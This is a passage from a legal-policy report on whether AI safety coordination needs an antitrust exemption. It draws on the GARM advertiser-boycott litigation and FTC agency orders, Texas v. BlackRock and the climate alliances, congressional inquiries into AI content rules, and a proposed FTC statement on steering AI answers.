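The scope of an exemption affects how easily companies could find a pretext for delaying a product. If the list of covered risks included bias and misleading content, they would always have one, because some model is always giving a biased answer. If it included only weapons and loss of control, they would need a worrying test result. That is a real restriction, but it may weaken over time, because more capable models are more likely to produce such results. A short list reduces the number of pretexts but not the profit from using one. Time limits and independent tests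 would do more to reduce that profit, whatever the list contained.

### Whether existing law is enough

Other opponents think companies can already do most of what they need to do. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer differing degrees of protection and leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One of the Chamber's experts proposed a standard-setting organization, which could publish a test for dangerous capabilities and let each developer decide whether to use it.

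The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, wants the antitrust agencies to go a little further and state that genuine joint ventures in AI research are "presumptively procompetitive" if they keep to activities such as research, testing and validation. Officials would then assume that a joint testing project helped competition, and would need a good reason to challenge it.

This argument depends much more on what companies want to do than on which risk they cite. They can probably exchange warnings or write voluntary benchmarks lawfully, whether the subject is nerve agents or false claims about voting, so a wider list of risks would mostly add cooperation that is already lawful. Some of the Chamber's experts thought ordinary analysis under the rule of reason could deal with the issue. Existing law can also handle a joint pause, but after *Professional Engineers*, courts would quite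 likely rule against the companies.

Guidance would not fully solve this problem, since it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A favorable letter from the Justice Department might have influenced the judge in the subscribers' suit that Huamani described, but it could not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

### Regulation instead of private agreement

A third group would rather have the government set the rules. One of the Chamber's experts called for "ex ante regulation", meaning rules that developers must satisfy before anyone is hurt, arguing that the major developers have shown they lack the incentive to prevent the danger. A law could bind a reckless developer that would never sign a pact. It would also let elected officials, rather than companies that may profit from delay, decide how much delay the public should accept.

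These advantages hold however broadly the statute defines AI safety, but they are clearest for catastrophic risks. Congress could order every developer to withhold a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, but it would have more difficulty dictating what chatbots may tell voters, because the First Amendment limits government control of speech.

Many of the exemption's opponents do not want regulation either. Ferguson treats the proposed rules as part of the scheme. Bessent warned the House committee that large labs could capture their regulators. According to Pringle, President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Opponents can therefore defeat an exemption together without agreeing on what should replace it. A company facing a dangerous test result next spring might then have no law to follow and no permission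 to coordinate with competitors.

Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption but not talks between the companies, and they propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Supporters of a narrow exemption could likewise make it temporary, so that protection for joint pauses ends once federal rules take effect.

### How much antitrust law discourages useful work

Supporters of an exemption reply that company lawyers already forbid harmless and useful contact. The case for protecting mere warnings depends heavily on this chilling effect, since warnings are probably lawful already.

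Most of the evidence is testimony, mainly from the Frontier Model Forum's director and Helen Toner. Both are well placed to know, but the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, and Toner's sources are anonymous. Companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers prohibited a conversation or only asked to attend it. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed an exemption, conceded that fear of legal risk might deter cooperation that helps competition. This prediction is reasonable, but the expert gave no example.

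Officials have given the lawyers some reason to be careful. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to ensure that companies were not "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The remark's vagueness probably makes it more worrying to a lawyer, because Assefi did not distinguish between companies warning each other about stolen accounts and companies making agreements about products.

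Antitrust law clearly does not prevent all useful contact between AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and by April 2026 they and Google were sharing information about signs of distillation. The law may still prevent or slow some contact, and nobody has published a good measure of how much.

Evidence that antitrust law deters joint pauses would not settle the argument, because opponents of an exemption want the law to deter them. Supporters need evidence that companies are forgoing lawful cooperation. A dated example of a company's lawyers stopping it from warning another company would be much more persuasive than general testimony. So would a specific plan that a company submitted to the Justice Department, which then refused it or did not answer for a year.

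The companies' public statements have not helped their case. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, Sam Altman replied for OpenAI that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption, and a month later AI companies were reported to be seeking a broad one. Altman's statement is not a legal opinion, and he may have meant only that each company could slow down by itself or that talks were already lawful. But if OpenAI can do what it has in mind without an exemption, Congress has less reason to grant one. Before voting on any list of risks, legislators could ask each company to name an agreement it would sign under the exemption but cannot sign now.

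## How the advertisers' coalition GARM was challenged and closed

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, or GARM, was a coalition of advertisers, advertising agencies and online platforms that wrote common rules on which online material should not carry ads. It is probably the closest recent American example of rival companies agreeing on a content standard. It lasted five years. A House committee accused it of organizing boycotts, the social media company X sued its parent body, and the FTC took action against the six largest advertising agencies over their use of its standards.

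### How the brand-safety floor worked

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, launched GARM in 2019. The founding members included Adidas, Mars, Mastercard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). They wanted to protect "brand safety", the industry's term for keeping ads away from material that advertisers find harmful. Software places most online ads automatically, so a toy maker may not know that its ad is running next to a terrorist's video until a customer complains.

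The American agencies' trade association had started a similar group, the Advertiser Protection Bureau, a year earlier. According to the law firm Proskauer's analysis of the FTC's complaint, the two groups together produced a "brand safety floor", which listed categories of material "not appropriate for any advertising support". A separate "suitability framework" covered sensitive material above the floor and let each advertiser choose how much risk to accept. For example, a toy maker might avoid advertising next to news reports about a war, while an insurance company might accept it.

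The first categories below the floor included online piracy and spam, and few people objected. The FTC alleges that the agencies then expanded the list to "debated sensitive social issues" and, in June 2022, to misinformation. The misinformation category was much harder to apply than piracy because people disagree about which claims are false, and a news site judged to be publishing misinformation risked losing most of its advertising.

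X and the WFA disagree about how far GARM's rules bound its members. The WFA has always called the rules voluntary. Some of X's own exhibits support this, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary openly hostile to X's owner, Elon Musk. In one email, GARM's leader, Rob Rakowitz, told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member". X argued that the rules required members to agree in advance to act together, according to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). No court has decided which description is right.

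### The House report and GARM's closure

In a July 2024 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating companies to "demonetize" platforms, podcasts and news outlets that its members disliked. The majority specifically accused GARM of colluding to cut X's revenue after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in October 2022. The committee's Democrats disagreed in *Delusion of Collusion*, which describes the companies' decisions about where to advertise as independent and concludes that the majority's real aim was to silence criticism of harmful content.

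The committee's report had no legal force, but X cited it in a lawsuit against the WFA and several advertisers, filed in a federal court in Texas on 6 August 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). X alleged that GARM had set off a "massive advertiser boycott" by telling members of its concerns about whether Twitter was still meeting the coalition's standards. X claimed that at least 18 members stopped advertising on the platform in November and December 2022 and that dozens more cut their spending substantially.

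X had to show that the advertisers had agreed to leave, not just that many left at once. It argued that leaving was against each advertiser's own interest and made sense only as part of a joint plan. The defendants replied that they had made "individual decisions about their individual advertising plans", according to MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*. Their explanation is plausible because a new owner had just promised to loosen the platform's content rules, and cautious brand managers could have decided to pause their campaigns without a trade association's advice.

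Rumble, a video platform that hosts Donald Trump's Truth Social network, filed a similar suit the same month against the WFA, the drinks company Diageo, the agency group WPP and its media-buying company, GroupM.

Two days after X sued, the WFA announced that GARM would stop work because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). No judge had yet considered whether GARM had broken the law. The WFA and advertisers such as Nestlé and Shell stayed in court and won the first round nearly 20 months later.

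### Why the judge dismissed both suits

Two judges withdrew from X's case before it reached Judge Jane Boyle, who was also hearing Rumble's. She dismissed Rumble's suit mainly because Rumble had filed it in the wrong place. She agreed with the defendants that it had "nothing to do with Texas", according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*. Rumble could still sue elsewhere, and the ruling did not address whether the defendants had organized a boycott.

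On 26 March 2026, Judge Boyle dismissed X's claims against the Danish energy company Ørsted and some other foreign companies for lack of jurisdiction, and the rest of its claims because X had not shown antitrust injury.

To recover damages under antitrust law, a private plaintiff must show that its loss came from harm to competition, not just that an antitrust violation caused the loss. The leading case is *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), in which a large company bought several failing bowling centers and kept them open. Rival centers sued because they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the rivals were complaining of too much competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Antitrust Standing Room Only* discusses X's case as an application of this rule and notes that an agreement can be illegal even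 if a particular plaintiff cannot recover damages for it.

Judge Boyle considered two ways a boycott of X might have harmed competition. The first was by helping X's competitors. In an earlier Fifth Circuit case, *Doctor's Hospital*, a large hospital allegedly got a health care network to exclude a smaller rival, which could have let the large hospital charge more. X alleged nothing comparable. Pinterest, one of the defendants, also sells advertising space, but X did not claim that advertisers had promised Pinterest they would boycott X.

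The other possibility was that the boycott restricted competition among advertisers. Judge Boyle contrasted GARM with the lumber retailers in *Eastern States*, a 1914 Supreme Court case. The retailers had circulated the names of wholesalers that sold directly to the public, so that other retailers would stop buying from them. These retailers were middlemen protecting their position between wholesalers and customers. GARM did not buy advertising space to resell, and its members did not try to stop anyone else from advertising on X. If GARM stood in X's way, she wrote, that was "the equivalent of the advertiser-customers themselves deciding not to deal".

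X had therefore lost only because "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", according to the opinion as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for the food company Tyson. It did not matter that X had earned less or might have had to cut its prices.

Judge Boyle held that X's claim failed even if the advertisers had organized a group boycott, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. She did not find that they had acted independently, so the ruling cleared them of less than many headlines suggested. She also did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protects such a boycott, as the Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* notes.

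### The settlement and the appeal that continued

The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors* wrongly reported that Judge Boyle had "denied X the right to appeal". She dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, which stopped X from filing an improved complaint against the same defendants but not from appealing. X soon appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-10394.

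X and the WFA settled on 29 July 2026. The WFA (2026) announced that it "will not form or restart GARM or a similar initiative". The statement does not mention a payment or define "similar". The WFA had won in the trial court and had closed GARM almost two years earlier, so it ended the case by giving up something it was no longer using. Still, the promise has no stated time limit and would presumably prevent the WFA from organizing a new coalition even if the Fifth Circuit ruled that the old one had been lawful.

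X dropped only its claims against the WFA, though some coverage implied that the whole dispute was over. Engadget, for example, reported that X had "dismissed its claims". A week later, X asked the Fifth Circuit to revive its case against ten advertisers, calling their conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have since asked the court to uphold the dismissal, as Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reports. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

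Two outside briefs criticize Judge Boyle's reasoning. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, argues that she combined two separate questions. One is whether the boycott harmed competition, which determines whether it was illegal. The other is whether X's loss came from that harm, which determines whether X may sue. On the second question, a court should assume that the boycott was illegal and look only at the connection to the plaintiff's loss.

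The institute thinks X easily passes that test. X alleged that a group of buyers with collective monopsony power (the power of dominant buyers over a seller) refused to buy from it. If such a boycott is illegal, the seller that loses the sales is an obvious victim. The institute takes no position on whether X adequately alleged harm to competition. Judge Boyle also ruled against X on that point, and the Fifth Circuit could uphold her decision on that ground alone.

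The other brief, *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026), takes X's side. Yun argues that a boycott can cause antitrust injury even if none of the victim's competitors are involved, because a trading partner suffers directly when members of a trade association bargain with it jointly. Yun cites *Professional Engineers* and two later Supreme Court cases. In one, dentists jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. In the other, lawyers in Washington refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more.

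These cases are good evidence that a boycott of a trading partner can be illegal, but weaker evidence that the partner can collect damages, because the federal government brought all three and does not have to show antitrust injury. Yun also relies on Fifth Circuit precedent, which may matter more to the judges. The dismissal is therefore somewhat vulnerable to reversal, and a company planning a joint content standard shouldn't treat it as settled law.

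### The FTC's theory about advertising agencies

X had sued advertisers, which buy advertising space. In its action over GARM, the FTC instead targeted agencies, which sell advertisers the service of choosing and buying that space.

Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG) were the first to accept conditions from the FTC, in June 2025, when they were seeking to merge in a $13 billion deal. The FTC finalized the conditions that September. The combined company may not deny publishers advertising because of their political views, including views on what counts as misinformation, according to Marketing Dive. It also may not use general lists of publishers to include or exclude on that basis, though it can make a list for an individual client that asks for one.

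On 15 April 2026, twenty days after Judge Boyle's ruling, the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in the same federal district. The FTC alleges that the agencies used to compete by offering better or cheaper ways to keep clients' advertisements away from harmful material, but from 2018 worked through GARM and the Advertiser Protection Bureau to adopt a common minimum standard. It says advertisers therefore lost the benefit of "differentiated brand-safety standards" that might have suited them better. Havas, the last of the six large agencies, later agreed to a similar order, according to the FTC.

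The theory is fairly ordinary in antitrust law, since companies can restrict competition on quality as well as on price. The emails that Proskauer quotes from the complaint also look bad for the agencies. An official at the agencies' trade association wrote that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". Other messages described their work as a chance to "collaborate not compete" and compared the secrecy of the discussions to the film *Fight Club*.

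The agencies could reasonably have answered in court that many of the largest advertisers had founded GARM themselves, even though advertisers were the customers whom the common floor supposedly hurt. These founders may have wanted one standard because it is easier to tell a platform to follow one set of rules than six. The FTC could reply that smaller advertisers had no part in that choice, and that some would have preferred an agency willing to buy cheap space on sites below the floor. To decide between these accounts, a judge would need evidence about what clients wanted and what they paid.

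Nobody presented such evidence, because the advertising agencies settled without admitting liability. To file its complaint, the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that the agencies were breaking the law. Chairman Andrew Ferguson made that decision alone, as the only other commissioner had recused himself. A federal judge later approved the orders, but a judge who approves a settlement decides whether its terms are acceptable, not whether the accusations are true. The Clayton Act reflects this difference by letting private plaintiffs use some government antitrust victories as evidence in their own lawsuits, but not consent judgments that a court enters before hearing any testimony.

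Companies also have reasons to settle that have little to do with guilt. Omnicom and IPG wanted to complete their merger. By 2026, the others probably had little to lose by promising not to revive GARM's standards, because the coalition had closed.

The orders still bind the companies that signed them. They last ten years, with an outside monitor for the first five. They also go further than the complaint. For example, they forbid certain lists based on publishers' commitment to diversity, although Proskauer finds nothing about diversity in the complaint's account of the conspiracy. While the orders are good evidence of what today's FTC dislikes, they are weak evidence of what antitrust law forbids, because a settlement can include terms that the government might not have won at trial.

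### Whether AI companies resemble advertisers or agencies

The election agreement has a lot in common with GARM's standards. Rival companies would adopt shared rules about disputed political material, and some of the people affected would call the rules censorship. But the legal analysis depends heavily on the companies' place in the market.

| | X's suit | FTC's cases | Election agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
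| Who agreed, or allegedly agreed | Advertisers | Advertising agencies | AI companies |
| Their role | Buyers of advertising space | Sellers of a service | Sellers of chatbots |
| Who might lose | X, a seller | Advertisers, the agencies' clients | Subscribers and app makers |
| Result so far | Dismissed; on appeal | Settled without admission | Hypothetical |

AI companies that agree on what their chatbots will discuss are sellers agreeing on a feature of competing products, so they look much more like the agencies than the advertisers. Judge Boyle dismissed X's case mainly on the ground that customers had simply decided what to buy. That reasoning would not help the AI companies. Her opinion could even help a plaintiff, because she wrote that the basic question is whether consumers have been harmed. Subscribers who find the same gap in every leading chatbot are consumers with a plausible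 complaint about quality and choice. They would still have to prove an agreement and harm to competition, and it might be hard to put a price on the missing answers.

The companies would be in a worse position if they enforced their rules by cutting off an app maker. X lost partly because nobody had tried to exclude it for a competitor's benefit. An app maker might compete with the companies' own chatbots, which would make the case much more like the one in which a hospital had its rival excluded.

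The advertisers' case is a better comparison when AI companies act as buyers. If several of them refused to license training data from a website full of extremist material, they would be customers declining a product for their own use, and Judge Boyle's reasoning would fit well. But the AI safety agreements under discussion mostly concern what companies build, sell or withhold.

Because AI companies also compete on safety, the FTC's theory could in principle apply to the weapons agreement. But its actual orders are much narrower. They concentrate on news, politics and social commentary and exempt fraudulent content, so they do not suggest that the FTC would object to a common standard on bomb-making instructions. Ferguson complained that the agencies had distorted "the marketplace of ideas", an objection that would not easily apply to a rule against helping someone make nerve gas. Proskauer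 expects the FTC to look for similar agreements in other industries, including technology.

By the FTC's account, GARM's floor began with piracy and spam and included misinformation within four years, and no legislature had to approve the change. If Congress defined AI safety to include standards on "harmful content," the same kind of growth would have legal protection. A shorter list might not have saved GARM, however. X's complaint was about losing advertisers after it changed its content rules, and it would probably have objected to a common standard even without the misinformation category.

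### What an exemption would have prevented

Neither a statute limited to catastrophic risks nor the six items in the Schiff–Banks bill would have helped GARM. Even a wide exemption that covered content standards would have solved only some of the coalition's problems.

The exemption would have helped most against the FTC. Agencies that met the statute's requirements could have answered the charge of collusion by showing that Congress had allowed their conduct. The exemption would have had to cover the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition as well as the Sherman Act, because the FTC relied on both. It would also have had to override state law, because eight states joined the complaint. Omnicom and IPG might still have accepted conditions to get their merger approved, but the FTC would have had a weaker reason to ask for these particular conditions.

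An antitrust exemption would not have stopped the House investigation, because congressional committees can investigate lawful conduct and often do so when they want to change the law. GARM would still have faced much the same bad publicity and release of internal emails. Some legislators might have investigated it more eagerly if Congress had given it special protection.

Even with an exemption, X could have sued, because an exemption is a defense that a company raises after a lawsuit begins. How quickly the defense ends the case depends on its conditions. If companies only had to publish their standard and leave members free to ignore it, a judge might be able to dismiss a suit within months. The Schiff–Banks bill's "exclusive purpose" test would take longer to apply, because a judge would usually need evidence of the companies' motives and the plaintiff would want to read their emails.

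GARM would probably have failed the exclusive-purpose test even if the bill had covered content, because its members wanted to protect their brands and sales as well as avoid funding harmful material. That commercial motive helped them in court, where Judge Boyle treated GARM as a group of customers pursuing their own economic interests. AI companies would have similar trouble meeting the test with most content standards, since a chatbot that invents election results damages its maker's reputation as well as misleading voters.

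GARM closed because of the cost of defending a lawsuit, without having lost in court. OpenAI and Google could pay for years of litigation, as Nestlé and Shell did, but a small nonprofit that writes standards for them might be as vulnerable as GARM was. Plaintiffs could also target the nonprofit itself. Yun's brief cites *Hydrolevel*, a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after volunteers used its name to suggest that a company's boiler safety device was dangerous. One of the volunteers worked for a competing manufacturer.

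Congress could reduce this danger by making unsuccessful plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal costs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already allows this for qualifying research ventures and standards bodies, but only if the claim was frivolous or the plaintiff behaved unreasonably. The American Antitrust Institute thinks X adequately alleged an antitrust injury, so X's claim might not meet that test. A rule that made every losing plaintiff pay would protect a body like GARM better, but it would also deter ordinary subscribers, who have far less money than X, from bringing a good case against a real cartel.

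## Official action against climate investor alliances and AI companies' content rules

Insurers, banks and investment firms formed alliances in the early 2020s to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and Republican state officials accused many members of breaking antitrust law. One of these disputes went to court as *Texas v. BlackRock*, in which the states allege that the defendants reduced output. That allegation makes the case a closer comparison than GARM for AI companies that want to hold back a product.

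### How climate pledges became an antitrust case

Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, and two more states joined within weeks. The three firms own shares in nine competing American coal producers. Together they hold about 25% to 34% of each of seven producers and smaller stakes in the other two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The states allege that the firms used these shares to make the producers mine less coal and so raise its price, something the producers could not lawfully have agreed among themselves to do.

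BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard all joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) in 2021. Its members promised to work toward net zero emissions for everything they managed by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals or by cuts elsewhere. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large polluters to cut emissions. The states say the firms then acted on these commitments, with BlackRock and State Street voting against coal company directors over poor climate disclosures and Vanguard meeting the managers of at least four producers.

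This would matter to antitrust law only if it reduced the supply of coal. The states claim that it did, because a coal company has "no realistic path" to lower emissions except to produce less. They point out that from 2019 to 2022 the price of thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn, rose 25.5% while the producers' output fell 19.2%. At those rates, a producer would get about 1% more revenue from almost a fifth less coal. In one Wyoming coal region, privately held companies raised their output by 6.1% over the same period.

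The defendants answer that 2019 is the wrong starting point, because the pandemic cut demand for coal in 2020. If the comparison starts in 2020, output rises. They also note that American coal production had been falling for decades.

### The federal agencies' statement

In May 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of a case it did not bring. The agencies argued that investors can violate the Clayton Act if they use shares in several competitors to reduce competition, and that an industry-wide initiative can be illegal even if it is public and has a social purpose. They said investors could still talk to managers about matters such as how a board oversees a company.

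The brief was fairly conventional, but in the press release the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, accused the firms of "climate change scaremongering" and presented the filing as part of the administration's mission to protect coal. The press release would be more useful to a company trying to predict the next case, since it shows which goals the agency dislikes. The brief is a better guide to what the agency would have to prove.

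### What the judge decided in August 2025

On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed three claims under state consumer law and let the rest of the case proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore establishes only that the states have a plausible case. The court has not decided whether the firms agreed on anything or whether their conduct affected the price of coal. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) stresses that the court has not yet taken up the case's "weighty economics questions".

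The judge found no direct evidence of an agreement. A firm that joins a climate initiative makes a promise to the public, though not necessarily to the other members. But BlackRock and Vanguard joined NZAM on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. All three then made similar statements and put similar pressure on the producers.

Similar behavior alone does not prove a conspiracy, so the judge looked for "plus factors", facts that make independent action less likely. The judge cited the firms' shared moral motive to fight climate change, their financial interest in higher coal prices, and their alleged effort to make producers disclose future output, which could help competitors coordinate. The judge considered the question "a close call" but ruled for the states, adding that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations".

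The defendants had compared the alliances to ordinary trade associations. In an earlier case, a trade association let manufacturers put its logo on products that met its quality standards, and the appeals court found no automatic violation because anyone could still sell products without the logo. Judge Kernodle thought the climate groups were different because they asked members for commitments and threatened the whole coal industry. This suggests that an AI standards body could defend an optional label much more easily than a pledge to act.

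The firms also relied on the Clayton Act's exemption for people who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them to lessen competition substantially. The judge cited the Supreme Court's rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly and found that this one did not apply if the allegations were true. The firms may still prove that it protects them. An exemption that depends on disputed facts can leave a company in court for years, even if it eventually wins.

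### Whether cutting emissions means cutting output

In *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (2026), Cynthia Hanawalt and Andy Fitch of Columbia's climate law center argue that the states have confused greenhouse gas emissions with the supply of coal. They say antitrust law protects the supply of goods that people buy, such as coal, and nobody in this case was buying greenhouse gases. A company could reach net zero by paying for offsets, which are emission cuts or removals elsewhere, and keep mining as much as before. If so, competitors can learn little from a net-zero pledge about how much the company plans to produce.

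They also accuse the states of misdescribing the alliances' documents. The states wrote that Climate Action 100+ had measures that "require" cuts in coal production, but those measures were two of eighteen factors in a scoring system. A supposed promise to stop supporting new coal projects was one of five options on a list.

This is a good objection to treating every climate pledge as an output agreement, but it is weaker for coal than for most products. Climate Action 100+ wrote that under net zero "coal production declines towards zero". Vanguard told coal companies that meeting the Paris climate targets would require less thermal coal. The states still have to show that the three firms agreed to bring about a decline in coal production and that their pressure worked.

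### The settlement and what remains of the case

After the ruling, BlackRock called the lawsuit "absurd" and Vanguard promised to "vigorously defend" itself, according to PYMNTS. Less than seven months later, in February 2026, Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle but denied doing anything unlawful.

The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the other terms, most of which last five years. Vanguard may not urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions, and it may not threaten to sell its shares to influence a decision. It must also leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, and stay out of groups that advocate specific emissions or output targets. These terms would restrict Vanguard even if it acted alone, although the Sherman Act claims concern only joint action. Like the advertising agencies' settlements,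 the terms are better evidence of what the officials wanted than of what the law requires.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the Texas lawsuit, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) noted in April. They have asked the judge to dismiss claims based on electricity buyers' losses, arguing that these buyers are too far removed from the coal market, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December 2026. AI companies could not make the same argument against their own subscribers, who buy directly from them.

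Democratic officials have also brought climate antitrust cases. Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring for decades to delay renewable energy, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 because the allegations did not amount to valid antitrust claims, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*. The two rulings rest on different facts, but together they suggest that an official's decision to sue does not reliably predict the result.

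### What happened to the net-zero alliances

| Alliance | Notable departures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers (NZIA) | Munich Re, March 2023; Axa, May 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Asset managers (NZAM) | Vanguard, 2022; BlackRock, January 2025 | Suspended in January 2025; dropped its 2050 commitment that October |
| Banks (NZBA) | Six large US banks, around the end of 2024; HSBC and Barclays, 2025 | Closed in October 2025 |

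The evidence that legal pressure mattered is strongest for the insurers. Munich Re's chief executive said the company had very few ways to work with others on climate "without exposing ourselves to material antitrust risks", as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. In May 2023, after Munich Re had left the alliance, 23 state attorneys general wrote to its members questioning whether their joint commitments were legal. Several more insurers then left, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*.

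The alliance's rules were not especially strict. UNEP, the UN agency that had convened the alliance, described members in its *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* as committed to "unilaterally and independently" reducing the emissions linked to the businesses they insured. It also said the companies reconsidering their membership were mainly those with a lot of American business. Hanawalt and Fitch point out that competition authorities in the European Union, Britain, Japan and elsewhere have endorsed some cooperation on sustainability. But a European insurer with American customers can still be sued in Texas.

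The UN replaced the alliance with a forum that it chairs. The forum began with 19 insurance companies and other industry participants, along with groups of 16 regulators and 11 scientists and civil society representatives. Its chairman, Butch Bacani, told Dyson (2024) that the old alliance had complied with antitrust law but that the new design was "even safer". Munich Re, Swiss Re, Axa, Allianz and Zurich were not among the initial participants. Including officials may therefore reduce the legal risk without bringing back the companies whose participation matters most.

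BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance partly for legal reasons. It told clients that its memberships had caused confusion about its practices and "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". It left about six weeks after the states sued, but the lawsuit was not the only new pressure. Donald Trump had just won the presidency, and Republicans now controlled both houses of Congress. Vanguard had left in 2022, well before the suit, but the states sued it over its earlier membership.

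NZAM suspended its work that January. When it finished a review in October, it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities", according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). The alliance survived by dropping this commitment, its most important, which the states had cited in court.

The banks' reasons for leaving their climate alliance are the least clear. The alliance had almost 150 members at its peak, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) dates the departures from late 2024, after Trump's victory. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) notes that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. But banks also earn money by lending to oil and gas companies, so they had a financial reason to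 leave, and the change of government gave them a convenient time to do so.

The Dutch bank Triodos left the alliance in April 2025 because the alliance had become too weak after most members voted for less demanding requirements, according to Stegeman (2025), in *Netherlands*. Stegeman, the bank's chief economist, blames the other departures on a preference for short-term profits and wants binding rules instead of voluntary ones. Triodos competes partly on its reputation for ethical banking, so its view is not neutral either. Still, an antitrust exemption would not have kept Triodos in the alliance, and it might not have kept the banks that found the promise too costly.

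### Congress and the AI companies' content rules

So far, officials have pressured AI companies over content mostly by demanding documents. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI systems could produce. His theory was that the administration had pressed the companies, or worked with them, to censor lawful speech.

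The committee subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025 and sent further letters in March 2026. Companies can decline a letter, unlike a subpoena, which is a legal order, but few want to offend a committee that writes the laws they work under. Neither is a finding of wrongdoing, and a congressional committee cannot convict or fine a company for breaking antitrust law.

Jordan's 2025 letters also differ from an antitrust case because he was asking whether the government had influenced each company. A company could have given in to such pressure without speaking to a competitor, so an antitrust exemption would not address his questions and might invite more of them. The Schiff–Banks bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and a similar notice about a content standard would create the kind of correspondence with officials that he wanted to see.

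The same committee had already investigated GARM, and X later cited the committee's report in court. An AI company's internal messages about election answers could be just as useful to a private plaintiff drafting a complaint, even if the inquiry that uncovered them found nothing illegal.

### The FTC's proposed statement on steering answers

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers an AI system's answers without telling them. This could include steering meant to comply with Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had asked for a statement on state AI laws and cited Colorado's as one that might force models to give false results.

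Under the FTC's usual test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a bank buys a model advertised as predicting which applicants will repay their loans. If the developer has quietly adjusted the scores so that two groups get similar approval rates, the bank is not getting what it thinks it bought. A deception complaint would be much weaker if the developer had explained the adjustment.

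Disclosure is therefore an obvious way to comply, and it limits how far a deception theory can override a state law. A developer could follow Colorado's law without deceiving customers by telling them how it complies. To object despite the disclosure, the FTC would have to argue, under a different legal theory, that the adjustment itself harms customers.

A more basic difficulty is that developers steer every chatbot. They choose the training data, reward some answers over others and write instructions that users never see, so there are no unsteered answers to use as a baseline. The FTC could reasonably focus on companies that advertise a product as neutral or accurate and then secretly make it less so. A broader reading would cover almost any product, which would let officials single out the steering they disagree with.

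A broad reading could also cover security measures, such as the altered answers that federal agencies recommend giving to suspected distillers. A legitimate startup given such answers by mistake would be paying for a product that its supplier had secretly made worse. The FTC would probably not bring a case over this, but the example shows how hard it is to object to hidden steering in general while encouraging it for security.

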